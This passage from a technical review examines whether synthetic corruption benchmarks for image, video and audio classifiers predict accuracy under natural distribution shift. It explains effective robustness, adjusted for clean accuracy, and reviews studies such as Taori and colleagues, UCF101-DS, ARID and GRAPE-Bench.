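The ten classifiers rank in nearly the same order on synthetic and real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. But their error rates differ between the two tests by up to seven points in either direction, and the benefit of training differs even more. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and by 7 on real blur, so the benchmark improvement was almost three times the improvement on real blur.

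With only 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a margin of error of about three points. Four of the ten classifiers are within 0.6 points of each other on real blur, so their order is uncertain. In the published table, the four blur values for ResNet-152 average 72 instead of the stated 58, apparently because they were divided by AlexNet's error rates. Converting them back gives 58, the figure used for the rank correlation here.

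### Why raw correlation misleads

The obvious way to check a corruption benchmark's ranking of models is to correlate their accuracy under corruption with their accuracy under natural shift. This correlation is usually high, because a more accurate model tends to do better on every test. It can therefore reach 0.9 even if the corruption test adds nothing to what clean accuracy already predicts.

Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between image classifiers' accuracy on colour corruptions and their accuracy across neighbouring video frames. Taori and colleagues later controlled for clean accuracy and found correlations of 0.1 to 0.5. Data preparation may explain part of the gap, since Taori and colleagues used frames that human experts had checked for wrong labels and heavy blur.

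One network in their collection, trained on pictures with altered colour saturation, lost 1 point of accuracy under that corruption, while a baseline network lost 12. Across video frames, however, the first network lost 18 points and the baseline 19.

### Effective robustness step by step

Effective robustness removes the influence of clean accuracy by subtracting the accuracy expected from it. Taori and colleagues compute it as follows:

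1. Choose a group of ordinary models, trained on the standard training set with no extra data and no method meant to increase robustness. Taori and colleagues had 78.
2. Measure each model's clean accuracy, acc₁, and its accuracy on the shifted test set, acc₂.
3. Convert both to log-odds, logit(*a*) = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), and fit a straight line:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = m\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + b$$

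4. For any model *f*, read the expected accuracy β off this line, convert it back to an ordinary accuracy, and subtract it from the measured one:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

The log-odds scale reflects that a rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% is a bigger achievement than one from 50% to 51%. It also gave the best straight-line fits.

To test whether robustness to corruption predicts robustness to natural shift, a researcher computes ρ for each model on corrupted images and again on naturally shifted ones, then correlates the two sets of values. The correlation excludes the ordinary models because they are used only to define the lines.

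In the invented example below, four ordinary models lie exactly on both lines. The corruption line subtracts 1.2 from the log-odds, and the natural-shift line subtracts 0.8. All other figures are in per cent or percentage points.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Expected | ρ | Natural shift | Expected | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | 60 | 31 | 31 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Ordinary 2 | 70 | 41 | 41 | 0 | 51 | 51 | 0 |
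| Ordinary 3 | 80 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Ordinary 4 | 90 | 73 | 73 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Trained on noise | 75 | 62 | 47 | +15 | 56 | 57 | −1 |
| Trained on extra data | 85 | 63 | 63 | 0 | 74 | 72 | +2 |

The noise-trained model has a clean accuracy of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of 1.10. Subtracting 0.8 gives 0.30, which is a predicted accuracy of 57%, one point above the measured 56%. Across the six models, the raw correlation between accuracy under corruption and under natural shift is 0.91. However, the noise-trained model gains nothing under natural shift, although it is far above the line under corruption, and the only model that gains under natural shift has no gain under corruption.

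A positive ρ is not enough to recommend a model, because a training method can raise ρ while lowering accuracy everywhere. On one test of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks were on average 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the unmodified network.

### Where clean accuracy sets the trend

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary models follow a trend. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for such trends in more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. It used the probit scale, which works much like log-odds, and measured each line's fit by R², the share of variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

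| Original test | Shifted test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a new test set collected the same way | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, collected the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | synthetic fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | synthetic Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | cameras in new places | 0.881 |
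| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data mostly moved it along the line. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models to a different line, as it did on the wildlife camera data, so a trend fitted to one kind of model may not hold for another.

A corruption benchmark is useful for predicting accuracy under natural shift only if it improves on the prediction from clean accuracy. This is hard to do on ImageNetV2, where clean accuracy already predicts the shifted accuracy of ordinary models almost perfectly and requires no extra testing.

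Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the lines appear. Suppose the data form two clouds of points, one per class, in a space with *d* dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and moves them in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1),$$

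where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. The error of the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses. The movement therefore barely affects any classifier chosen beforehand. With α/γ = 0.7, clean accuracies of 80% and 90% become about 72% and 82%.

The theory also indicates when the line should fail. Pretraining data can contain information about the shift, which lifts some models above the line. A shift can also change the shape of the clouds, as Gaussian noise does because it changes each pixel independently, while neighbouring pixels in real pictures vary together. When Miller and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with noise that had the same covariance as the pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

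For some natural shifts, clean and shifted accuracy have no linear relationship. Miller and colleagues tested tumour classifiers on tissue samples from a new hospital, which differ mainly in staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the two accuracies negatively correlated. In such cases, clean accuracy gives no useful expected accuracy to subtract from the measured one, and an independent test of robustness would be most valuable.

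### Results for about 200 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues measured the effective robustness of 204 ImageNet models. Their natural shifts include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (household objects photographed in varied settings) and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. For the video collections they also ran a stricter test, which requires a model to classify both the chosen frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly. The table gives the correlation between ρ under corruption and ρ under each natural shift, excluding the ordinary models.

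| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid, single frames | YouTube-BB, single frames | ImageNet-Vid, all neighbours | YouTube-BB, all neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
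| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.64 | −0.60 |

Average robustness to corruption barely predicted robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but it was moderately predictive for video frames. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them, the correlation was 0.02.

Individual models show the same pattern. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix raised ResNet-50's average accuracy under corruption from 41.6% to 58.3%, but the resulting model was 0.1 points below the ImageNetV2 line. The model furthest above that line, by 2.1 points, was a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes instead of the usual 1,000, and its accuracy under corruption was only 47.3%.

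The correlation on ImageNetV2 may also be weak partly because the models differ little in their distance from the line. Nearly all of them lie between 1.4 points below it and 2.1 points above it, and accuracy on a test set of 10,000 pictures has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Testing all the models on the same pictures reduces the effect of chance, but chance probably still accounts for some of this small spread. This matters less for ObjectNet and the video frames, where the models spread more widely around the line.

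The strong correlations for neighbouring frames also need caution, because they probably reflect one unusual family of models, adversarially trained networks. The correlations are strongly positive for noise and JPEG compression and strongly negative for fog. This pattern matches these networks, which resist fine-grained changes but handle fog and low contrast unusually badly. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a higher error than AlexNet under both fog and low contrast.

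The correlations also depended heavily on how the corrupted images were stored, which makes them unreliable for predicting performance under natural shift. Taori and colleagues tested most corruptions in two ways, generating them in memory during the test and loading them from the saved ImageNet-C files, which have additional JPEG compression. The table shows the results for saved files. On ObjectNet, the correlation for brightness was 0.48 with saved files and 0.11 in memory. For Gaussian blur, it was 0.40 with saved files and −0.07 in memory.

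A correlation also does not show that training on the corruption would help. Brightness had the highest correlation with ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-50 trained on altered brightness was 0.3 points below the line. Training on JPEG compression raised accuracy on the single YouTube-BB frames by 6.3 points and ρ to 5.4 points, but it did not help consistently on the other natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied image sets was the only method that helped on several of them, and it did not always work. One network trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the ImageNetV2 line.

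### How the choice of corruptions changes the result

Taori and colleagues averaged over a fixed list of corruptions, so a better list might predict performance under natural shift more accurately. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this with 40 corruptions. For every pair, they measured how much training on one corruption made a network more robust to the other. They then used these results to group the corruptions into six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortion, and the sixth is mixed.

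They then assembled 1,000 random sets of corruptions for each design and tested 21 networks on them. For each set, they correlated the networks' accuracy drops with their drops on five natural test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, and two collections of drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. The table gives the mean correlations.

| Corruption set | Number of corruptions | Mean correlation |
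|---|---|---|
| 3 from each of 2 categories | 6 | 0.668 |
| 2 from each of 3 categories | 6 | 0.694 |
| 1 from each of 6 categories | 6 | 0.716 |
| 3 from each of 4 categories | 12 | 0.720 |
| 2 from each of 6 categories | 12 | 0.740 |
| 3 from each of 6 categories | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

The mean correlation rose when sets covered more categories and when they included more corruptions within each category. When Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions in the 12-corruption sets so that some categories had many and others few, it fell from 0.740 to 0.680 in the most uneven sets. Six corruptions spread evenly over the six categories gave a higher correlation than twelve spread very unevenly.

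ImageNetV2 did not follow the pattern. ImageNet-C had a correlation of 0.857 with it, higher than the 0.785 for the largest balanced sets.

The 0.857 and the 0.25 from Taori and colleagues measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Laugros and colleagues used the accuracy drop in percentage points, which still depends on clean accuracy. Among the ordinary models in the results of Taori and colleagues, ResNet-18 has 70% clean accuracy and loses 35 points under corruption, ResNet-152 has 78% and loses 31, and EfficientNet-B5 has 83% and loses 23. Drops on ImageNetV2 also shrink as clean accuracy rises, so the two sets of drops would correlate even if robustness to corruption didn't help with natural shift.

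Laugros and colleagues tested networks ranging from ResNet-18 to a much larger one pretrained on Instagram pictures, so the clean accuracies may not be as comparable as they state. Taori and colleagues report 84% clean accuracy for a network of the larger kind. It is still sensible to cover many categories evenly, since all the corruption sets were tested on the same 21 networks, but the gains are modest and need to be confirmed with effective robustness.

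### Training that resembles the test

Another problem with comparing training methods is that developers who follow the ImageNet-C rules and don't train on the test corruptions can still use a method that imitates one. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that overlaying shifted copies of a picture during training improved accuracy under motion blur, because the result looks like blur. Changing the colours did not help.

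To measure the resemblance, they represented each alteration by the average change it causes in the internal features of a standard network. The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \bar{f}_c \big\rVert,$$

where *f*(*a*) is the feature change caused by one sampled training alteration and *f̄*_c the average change caused by the corruption. The formula uses the closest sample instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. In one trial, they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in the training data, and error on impulse noise stayed low until its share was almost zero.

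Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with 512 combinations of nine common image alterations and measured how far each combination was from each test corruption in a feature space. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and error was above 0.6, so closer combinations generally had lower error. They then built new test sets from corruptions far from the ImageNet-C ones in that space. Methods designed to increase robustness did considerably worse on these, although some still beat ordinary training.

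A method's gain on a corruption benchmark is therefore likely to be larger than its gain on natural data that does not resemble the training alterations. The three-to-one ratio for blurred photographs is probably an example. For the same reason, a benchmark can rank ordinary models fairly but favour a model whose developers happened to pick training alterations similar to the benchmark's corruptions.

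### Real snow, fog and night

A more recent study produced results favourable to corruption tests. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They trained the networks on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes in ordinary weather, and tested them on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real street pictures taken in fog, rain, snow and at night.

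Over all conditions, the correlation between the networks' synthetic and real scores was 0.76. It varied greatly between conditions:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The weak result for night is unsurprising because the ImageNet-C brightness corruption makes images lighter. Frost textures predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real condition it can represent.

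Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions and that researchers need not collect real pictures. Their evidence does not support so strong a claim, because they report raw correlations without adjusting for clean accuracy. Their networks use designs from 2015 to 2023, so differences in general quality could produce much of the 0.76 correlation. However, quality alone would produce similar correlations for every condition, so it does not easily explain the gap between snow and fog. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, but it uses the same two datasets and is not an independent confirmation. The large studies that adjust for clean accuracy date from 2020 and 2021, and it is uncertain how far their results hold for current models.

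### Signal quality and content

One explanation for much of this evidence is that corruptions change only the quality of the signal. Natural shifts can change signal quality too, but they usually also change the objects, viewpoints and backgrounds in the recordings and the proportions of classes. If so, robustness to corruption should help with a natural shift only to the extent that the shift worsens signal quality.

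A change in class proportions can lower accuracy even when the quality of the recordings stays the same. Suppose a model gets 90% of one class right and 50% of another. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 70%. If the harder class makes up 80% of the recordings in a new place, accuracy falls to 58%. A corruption benchmark keeps the class proportions of the clean test set, so it cannot measure this loss.

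Hendrycks and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test of the explanation. They collected Google StreetView pictures of North American shopfronts, taken in 2019 with a new camera system, and trained networks to name the type of business. They then changed the camera, the year or the country, one at a time. The table shows error rates, in per cent, for ResNet-50 with ordinary training and with AugMix.

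| Test set | What changes | Ordinary | AugMix | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C blurs | synthetic blur | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Real blurry photographs | real blur | 58.7 | 54.4 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet-R | drawings, toys, embroidery | 63.9 | 58.9 | 5.0 |
| Shopfronts, same conditions | nothing | 27.2 | 26.6 | 0.6 |
| Shopfronts, older camera | camera | 28.6 | 28.0 | 0.6 |
| Shopfronts, France | country | 56.7 | 55.4 | 1.3 |

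The move to France doubled the error, and AugMix recovered only 1.3 of the 29.5 points lost. French shops have different architecture and window designs, which changes in picture quality do not imitate. The older camera raised the error by only 1.4 points, so even a network unaffected by the camera would have gained little.

Tests on pictures of clothing gave a similar result. When the size, viewpoint, zoom or visible part of the garment changed, ResNet-50's average score fell from 77.6 to 55.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. AugMix raised the score by 2.2 points under these changes and by 2.8 without them, so it added no extra robustness.

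The explanation also fits the results for ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints, and the higher correlations for video frames, where motion blur and compression are common. It suggests why varied training data sometimes helps when corruption training does not, because a larger collection can include more kinds of content.

ImageNet-R is one exception. It replaces photographs with paintings, toys and embroidery, a change that has little to do with signal quality. Yet DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error there from 63.9% to 53.2%, while the error on photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%. Taori and colleagues confirmed with their own method that this model was 10.2 points above the line. The correlation between robustness to corruption and robustness to ImageNet-R was only 0.35 across all their non-standard models, but 0.76 among models with robustness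 methods other than adversarial training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that standard networks rely too much on texture. DeepAugment and AugMix both distort texture, as drawings do, which would explain why the benefit carries over.

Real fog degrades the signal, so synthetic fog should predict performance in it, but the correlation was only 0.349, probably in part because the ImageNet-C recipe ignores distance. The tissue samples from a new hospital are a similar case. Differences in staining change how a sample looks but not the disease, and no corruption in ImageNet-C imitates them. Strong data augmentation reduced the differences between models at the new hospital but did not remove them.

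A narrower explanation covers these cases. Corruption scores predict performance under a natural shift when the shift changes local features such as texture, sharpness or colour and the corruptions change those features in a similar way. The scores predict performance on the drawings but not in the fog, so poor signal quality is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to be predictive.

ImageNetV2 is hard to explain even with this version of the claim. Its makers repeated the original collection procedure, so neither picture quality nor content should differ much, but the networks they tested lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. A later analysis that Hendrycks and colleagues cite attributes most of the loss to a statistical bias in how the pictures were selected and estimates the remaining drop at 3.6 points.

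## Evidence from naturally shifted video

Taori and colleagues ran many models on both corrupted and naturally shifted photographs, then adjusted for clean accuracy. No large study has done the same for video classifiers. The evidence for video comes from one purpose-built test set, several datasets collected for other reasons, and a 2026 comparison of models that answer questions about driving videos.

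### UCF101-DS

Schiappa and colleagues made UCF101-DS as a natural counterpart to their corrupted UCF101-P. They searched YouTube for the name of a UCF101 class plus up to two words describing a shift, such as "snow" or "at night", and sometimes added words like "prank" to find unusual footage. They kept videos that were shorter than 60 seconds and at least 256 pixels wide and high, checked by hand that each showed the labelled action, and cut them into clips of under ten seconds. This produced 4,708 clips from 536 videos, covering 47 of the 101 classes.

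They count 63 shifts in 15 categories, but their published list has only 14 categories. The 63 shifts are search terms, which include misspellings ("unsual" beside "unusual") and near-duplicates ("indoor" and "indoors"). The table compares the categories with the corruptions in common video benchmarks.

| Category | Clips | Similar corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Point of view (body camera, shaky, upside down) | 992 | rotation and camera shake, in part |
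| Outdoor scenery | 777 | none |
| Lighting | 616 | noise, in part |
| Style (animation, filters, text on screen) | 535 | none |
| Actor (animal, costume, toy) | 420 | none |
| "Unusual" footage | 378 | none |
| Weather | 287 | fog, rain, snow |
| Speed | 251 | skipped frames, for fast clips only |
| Crowd | 176 | none |
| Indoor scenery | 96 | none |
| Occlusion | 59 | blocked camera |
| Ethnicity | 50 | none |
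| Age | 47 | none |
| Behaviour (pranks, reactions) | 24 | none |

More than half of the clips belong to categories that no common corruption imitates.

Schiappa and colleagues concluded that the models they tested were generally not robust to these shifts. With both networks trained on clean UCF101 clips, the transformer MViT did better than the convolutional ResNet50, as it had on corrupted clips. They then retrained four networks on corrupted clips, using spatial corruptions, temporal corruptions, a mixture of both, or PixMix, which blends frames with fractal images. Schiappa and colleagues published these scores:

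| Training clips | MViT (transformer) | R2D1 | ResNet50 | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial corruptions | 0.08 | 0.86 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Temporal corruptions | 0.21 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| Mixture | 0.59 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| PixMix | 0.29 | 0.37 | 1.11 | 0.98 |

The score γ is 2 minus the ratio of the clean-trained network's accuracy to the corruption-trained network's, so a score above 1 means that training on corrupted clips raised accuracy on the real ones. That training multiplied a network's accuracy by 1/(2 − γ). ResNet50's scores of 1.06 to 1.16 therefore correspond to relative accuracy gains of 6% to 19%. MViT kept only about 52% of its clean-trained accuracy after spatial training and about 71% after training on the mixture.

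Even these conversions are approximate, because each score is an average over the shift categories. If the categories count equally, the 24 behaviour clips weigh as much as the 992 point-of-view clips. Gains and losses also count unequally, since a score can never exceed 2 but has no lower limit. If retraining left a network's accuracy unchanged in 13 categories but reduced its correct answers in the behaviour category from 12 clips to 2, that category would score 2 − 6 = −4, and the average over all 14 would drop to 0.64. So one tiny category could account for a score like MViT's 0.59, though probably not for all four of its low scores.

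The results on real clips only partly match those on corrupted clips. Spatial training and PixMix improved ResNet50 on both. The mixture made it less robust on corrupted clips but slightly better on real ones. After retraining, MViT gained little on corrupted clips and lost between 29% and 48% of its accuracy on real ones, a drop that the corruption results did not suggest. Losses that large are surprising for a change in training data, and testing the retrained MViT on clean UCF101 clips would help show whether its training went badly.

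### What UCF101-DS can support

UCF101-DS is better for judging a network's overall accuracy than its accuracy under a single shift. With about nine clips per video, the 50 ethnicity clips probably come from around six videos, and the 47 age clips from about five. Schiappa and colleagues report that MViT coped better with ethnicity and occlusion, and ResNet50 with age and playback speed. Except for the one on speed, these findings rest on too few videos to be reliable. Short clips may be another problem. If the haircut video with 76 clips was shorter than 60 seconds and its clips don't overlap, they average less than 0.8 seconds each, which leaves very little of the action to recognise.

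The dataset also lacks a matched set of ordinary footage. Measuring the effect of snow requires new clips of the same actions without snow, found by the same search and cut in the same way. The only baseline is the original UCF101 test set, which other people collected years earlier, so any drop in accuracy reflects both the named shift and every other difference between the two collections. Repeating a collection can itself lower measured accuracy, as ImageNetV2 showed for photographs.

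Four networks are also too few to estimate reliably how corruption scores correlate with accuracy on natural shifts, since even a correlation of 0.9 could arise by chance.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

An easier way to get natural shift is to train on one public dataset and test on another that has the same actions. Kim, Gowda and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Augmentation Training Makes Action Recognition Models More Robust*, matched 65 classes of UCF101 and 28 of HMDB51 to classes in Kinetics. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs, not Kinetics footage, trained them on the two smaller datasets and tested them on tens of thousands of Kinetics clips. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is the best result with training clips that software had shifted, tilted, sheared or zoomed.

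| Network | Trained on | Own test set | Kinetics | Kinetics, altered training clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM (convolutional) | UCF101 | 77.5 | 39.1 | 42.5 |
| Uniformer (transformer) | UCF101 | 52.1 | 18.8 | 23.6 |
| TSM | HMDB51 | 55.5 | 29.8 | 32.8 |
| Swin (transformer) | HMDB51 | 54.7 | 25.3 | 27.6 |
| Uniformer | HMDB51 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 15.3 |

Every network lost about half of its accuracy or more. Altering the training clips recovered between 5% and 15% of the loss, although Kim and colleagues list tilt and camera shake among the differences between the datasets. They also list poor lighting, unusual frame rates and different ways of performing an action. The class matching may account for part of the loss. For example, the matched breaststroke class includes backstroke, and the matched piano class includes organ playing, so a network has to give the old label to actions that were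 not in its training clips.

TSM beat the transformers in most of these tests, the opposite of what Schiappa and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues suggest that transformers need more training data than these small datasets provide. This agrees with the corruption results on UCF101-P, where, without pretraining on Kinetics, MViT was no more robust than X3D. Training on altered clips helped the transformers here. With UCF101 as the training set, it raised Swin's score from 37.1% to 42.3%, a larger gain than TSM's, so MViT's losses on UCF101-DS are weak evidence that such training harms transformers in general.

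Kim and colleagues did not test their networks on corrupted clips, so their results cannot show whether a corruption benchmark would have predicted the ranking.

### Dark videos

Darkness is the natural shift that software should be able to imitate most easily. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Arid*, filmed 11 volunteers performing 11 actions at night, in 18 indoor and outdoor places, and collected 3,784 clips. They also darkened the ordinary clips of HMDB51 by raising each pixel value *I*, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power:

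$$D = I^{1/\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.2 \text{ on average.}$$

At γ = 0.2 the exponent is 5, so a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 falls to 0.03, but one of 0.9 falls only to 0.59 and a white one stays white. The darkened clips had nearly the right overall brightness, with an average red value of 0.10 against 0.08 in the real night clips. But their contrast was much too high, with a standard deviation in red values of 0.18 against 0.10, because bright skies and windows in the daytime clips stayed bright. The recipe also adds no sensor noise, which real cameras produce in poor light.

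The common sets of corruptions also represent real darkness poorly. The brightness corruption in ImageNet-C lightens images, and the noise corruptions of Schiappa and colleagues add grain without darkening the video.

A later competition measured how much accuracy networks lose on real dark clips. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Going Deeper into Recognizing Actions in Dark Environments*, trained three networks on 643 ordinary HMDB51 clips of five actions and tested them on 722 dark clips of the same actions. For comparison, they also trained the networks on dark clips and tried DANN, a method that uses unlabelled dark clips to make a network's internal features similar for dark and well-lit footage. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score about 20.

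| Network | Trained on well-lit clips | With DANN | Trained on dark clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 26.4 | 35.2 | 46.3 |
| 3D-ResNet-50 | 24.1 | 36.1 | 75.1 |
| 3D-ResNeXt-101 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 76.9 |

Networks trained on well-lit HMDB51 clips did little better than guessing on dark clips. Darkness is only one cause, because the people, places and framing also differed. The HMDB51 clips come mostly from films, while the dark clips show volunteers acting out each action. Networks trained on dark clips also saw people and places that matched the test clips, and probably had more than twice as many clips to train on.

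Brightening the clips before classification did not consistently restore accuracy, although it should have if darkness only changed pixel values. In a second test with six actions, where all networks had trained on dark clips, a brightening method called Zero-DCE raised the accuracy of 3D-ResNeXt-101 from about 34% to 60%, but all four brightening methods made I3D and X3D slightly worse. Xu and colleagues also report that brightening lowered the accuracy of the network TSM by 7.65 points on average. That figure is doubtful because they give TSM's accuracy without brightening as 26.4% in one table and 34.5% in another. With the first value, brightening made almost no difference. The winning team in the competition reached 93.7% on this test by brightening the frames and adding a second network that processes motion, so the clips contain enough information to identify the actions.

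*OwlSight* (2025) built a larger collection of dark clips, Dark-101, by measuring the darkness of videos from Kinetics-700 and other sources and keeping those as dark as the average night clip from the earlier work. Dark-101 has 18,310 clips in 101 classes. Selecting clips by a measured property is an easy way to build a natural test from labelled data, though testing a model on clips from its own training collection may overstate its accuracy.

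### Actions without their usual setting

Some natural shifts leave the picture quality unchanged but remove the clues a model relies on. For *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) collected over 700 clips of people miming actions from 50 Kinetics classes, such as playing a violin with no violin. People can usually recognise a mimed action, but the convolutional video networks they tested did badly.

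To find out why, they covered either the people or everything around them with grey boxes in all Kinetics clips. These are the accuracies of one network, in per cent, on the 400-class validation set:

| Trained on | Original clips | People covered | Background covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 74.5 | 38.7 | 45.7 |
| People covered | 65.7 | 63.9 | 41.8 |
| Background covered | 65.8 | 45.7 | 65.3 |

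A network trained on video without any people still classified 65.7% of the original clips correctly, only 8.8 percentage points below one trained normally. A tennis court or a tractor in the clip is often enough to identify the class.

Standard corruptions do not reveal that a network relies on the court, because noise and blur leave the court in place. Such a network may even appear robust, since blur probably obscures a small moving racket more than a large green surface. Covering the person with a grey box is a useful artificial test of this dependence, which matters when a model is used in new places. It is not a corruption in the usual sense, because hiding the person can remove the action that the label names.

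### The same models on artificial and real conditions

*Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2026) tested a classifier that reads the positions of a person's joints instead of pixels. It added random jitter to the joints or deleted one, three or five of them per frame. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage grew, but the model's confidence in its answers stayed above 90%. The model was also overconfident on recordings from a real gym, so the artificial test exposed a fault that occurred under natural shift too. However, a single kind of failure cannot show whether corruption scores would rank several models correctly.

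The closest thing to the missing large study is *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 openly available video-language models with multiple-choice questions about two sets of videos. The first set has 10,841 artificially corrupted clips, with rain, snow, darkness or fog added to driving videos and eight other corruptions added to everyday scenes. The second has 572 real driving clips, nearly all filmed at night or in rain, snow or fog. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two pairs of similar-sized models. The clean column gives accuracy on the undamaged versions of all the clips in the first set.

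| Model | Clean | Artificial driving conditions | Real driving conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 83.2 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 (32 billion) | 82.1 | 66.1 | 79.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 (8 billion) | 79.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 (8 billion) | 76.9 | 61.4 | 76.0 |

In both pairs, the model that did better under all four artificial conditions did worse under all four real ones. Nvidia designed Cosmos-Reason2 for robots and vehicles, so training on real driving footage may explain its advantage.

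These reversals are the most striking cases. Across all 23 models, published accuracies on the corrupted and real sets have a correlation of 0.87, or 0.86 if only the four driving corruptions count. But accuracy on the clean clips has a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the real ones. With clean accuracy held constant, the correlation between corrupted and real accuracy is about −0.1. For these models, testing on corrupted clips added no useful information about accuracy in real bad weather beyond what the clean test provided.

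The real clips show different scenes and come with different questions from the artificial driving clips, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and most models scored higher on the real clips. This makes it hard to compare the difficulty of real and artificial rain. Many of the 23 models also belong to the same few families, and answering questions is a different task from choosing an action from a fixed list. Despite these limits, the result matches what Taori and colleagues found for several natural shifts in photographs.

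Fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on questions about the corrupted clips raised its accuracy on the real clips from 76.7% to 81.1%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the corruptions, because the model also practised answering this type of question. Fine-tuning it on clean copies of the same clips would have separated the two effects, but none of the three training methods did this.

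He and colleagues also varied the learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step changes the model. After two passes through the data, a version trained at a high rate scored 87.4% on held-out corrupted clips and 75.0% on real footage. A version trained at a low rate scored 87.3% and 81.8%. A developer comparing only the corruption scores would have had no reason to prefer the low-rate version, yet the high-rate version was worse on real footage than the model before fine-tuning.

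## Evidence from naturally shifted audio

Audio research, unlike video research, has recordings of the same people reading the same sentences in both real and simulated noise. The recordings come from CHiME-3 and CHiME-4, two challenges for speech recognition in noisy places. The systems transcribed speech rather than classifying it, so they were scored by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

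### The same sentences in real and simulated noise

For CHiME-3, described in *The third 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge*, Barker, Marxer and colleagues (2015) recorded twelve speakers on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside busy streets. The speakers read newspaper sentences from a tablet with six microphones. Four of them supplied the 1,320 recordings in the real test set.

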